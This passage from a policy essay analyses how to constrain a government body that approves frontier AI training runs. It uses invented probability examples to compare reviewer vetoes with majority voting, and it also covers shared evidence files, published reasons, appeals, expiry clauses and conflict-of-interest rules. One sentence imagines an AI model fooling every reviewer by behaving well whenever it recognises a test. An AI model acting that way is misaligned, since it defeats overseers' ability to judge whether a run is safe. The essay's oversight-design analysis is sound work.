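The obvious way to limit an approver's power is to have more than one approver. As an invented example, suppose three reviewers examine every run and make mistakes independently. Each catches an unsafe run with probability 0.6 and wrongly blocks a safe one with probability 0.1.

If any one of the three reviewers can veto a run, an unsafe run passes only when all three miss the danger, which happens with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. A safe run passes only when all three clear it, so it is wrongly blocked with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Under majority vote, an unsafe run passes if at most one reviewer catches the danger.

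| Rule | Unsafe runs that pass | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 10% |
| Any one of three can veto | 6.4% | 27.1% |
| Majority of three | 35.2% | 2.8% |

If 70 of 100 proposed runs are safe, moving from majority vote to individual vetoes would stop about nine more unsafe runs and block 17 more safe ones. That is worth it if an unsafe run does more than about twice as much harm as a safe run does good. Vetoes are clearly better for runs that could cause a catastrophe, while majority vote is probably better for routine ones.

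The two rules also create different opportunities for abuse. Suppose each of the three reviewers has a one in ten chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. With individual vetoes, someone who wants their own dangerous project approved needs all three to be corrupt, which has a probability of 0.1%. Someone who wants to block a rival needs only one, which has a probability of 27.1%. Under majority vote, either abuse requires at least two corrupt reviewers, which has a probability of 2.8%. Vetoes therefore protect well against an approver that favours itself but poorly against one that punishes competitors. Requiring reviewers to give reasons for a veto, and letting the developer appeal, would reduce the second problem while keeping the protection against the first.

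The much bigger weakness is that all three reviewers may rely on the same file from the developer. If the file leaves out the danger, as Boeing left out its simulator result, all three will miss it.

To see the effect, suppose that the developer's file reveals the danger in 75% of unsafe runs, and that each reviewer spots it 80% of the time when it is there. Each reviewer still catches 60% of unsafe runs, exactly as before. But with individual vetoes, the share of unsafe runs that pass rises from 6.4% to 25.6%:

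0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2³ = 0.256

Adding a hundred more reviewers would never bring the share of unsafe runs that pass below 25%, but improving one reviewer's evidence would reduce it much further. If one of the three reviewers ran its own tests, and those caught 60% of unsafe runs regardless of what the file showed, the share would fall to 11.2%. This is a strong argument for giving at least one approver embedded evaluators with their own access. It also suggests that lawmakers should prioritize requiring more sources of evidence over requiring more signatures.

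Reviewers who work from separate files can still share blind spots. They may have trained at the same few companies, or use the same AI model to help them read the evidence. Model A could fool all of them if it behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

### Other limits on an approver

Publishing the reasons for each decision is the easiest safeguard. In June the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get its model cleared. An office that doesn't know its own requirements can't apply them consistently, even if it is honest. Written reasons also create a record, so a researcher could check after three years whether developers that criticised the government waited longer than those that praised it. If a reason has to stay secret, a judge or a legislative committee could read the full version.

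An appeal protects a developer against a hostile refusal but doesn't correct a corrupt approval, because a company that got what it wanted won't appeal. Someone else, such as an inspector general or dissenting staff at the regulator, would need the right to challenge the approval. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should carry free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. These protections would guard developers against officials who wanted to control what a model says, whichever way the courts ruled on that question.

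Anthropic's June proposal instead limits the grounds on which the government could block a model to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would accelerate those risks. It also includes protection against favouritism. The limit on grounds would stop an official from openly refusing a model for its politics. It would restrict an approver of successor training much less, because almost every run in which AI does much of the work could count as automated research.

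How well an expiry date limits a power depends on who can renew it. Congress let the American law that created independent prosecutors to investigate presidents and their officials lapse in 1999, after administrations of both parties had been investigated and neither party wanted to renew it. By contrast, a president can renew a national emergency by signing a notice, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. A licensing power should therefore lapse unless the legislature votes to keep it, perhaps every three or four years. The refusal of a particular training run shouldn't become permission after a fixed period, but it could trigger a new hearing.

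Expiry has a more serious limit: if the approver also controls a strong successor model, it may be too powerful by the renewal date for the legislature to remove. The rule against approving one's own project is therefore the most important safeguard, since it keeps the power to refuse separate from the power that the models provide. Under this rule, the regulator would be barred from owning frontier models and its staff from holding shares in developers, and a body that the president can't dismiss would decide whether to approve the government's own training runs.

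The rule would have to cover the regulator's tools too, since AI judges tend to prefer their own output and the best AI will come from the companies under supervision. The regulator could use models from at least two rival companies and have people check the cases where the models disagree, though this wouldn't help if both models had the same fault.
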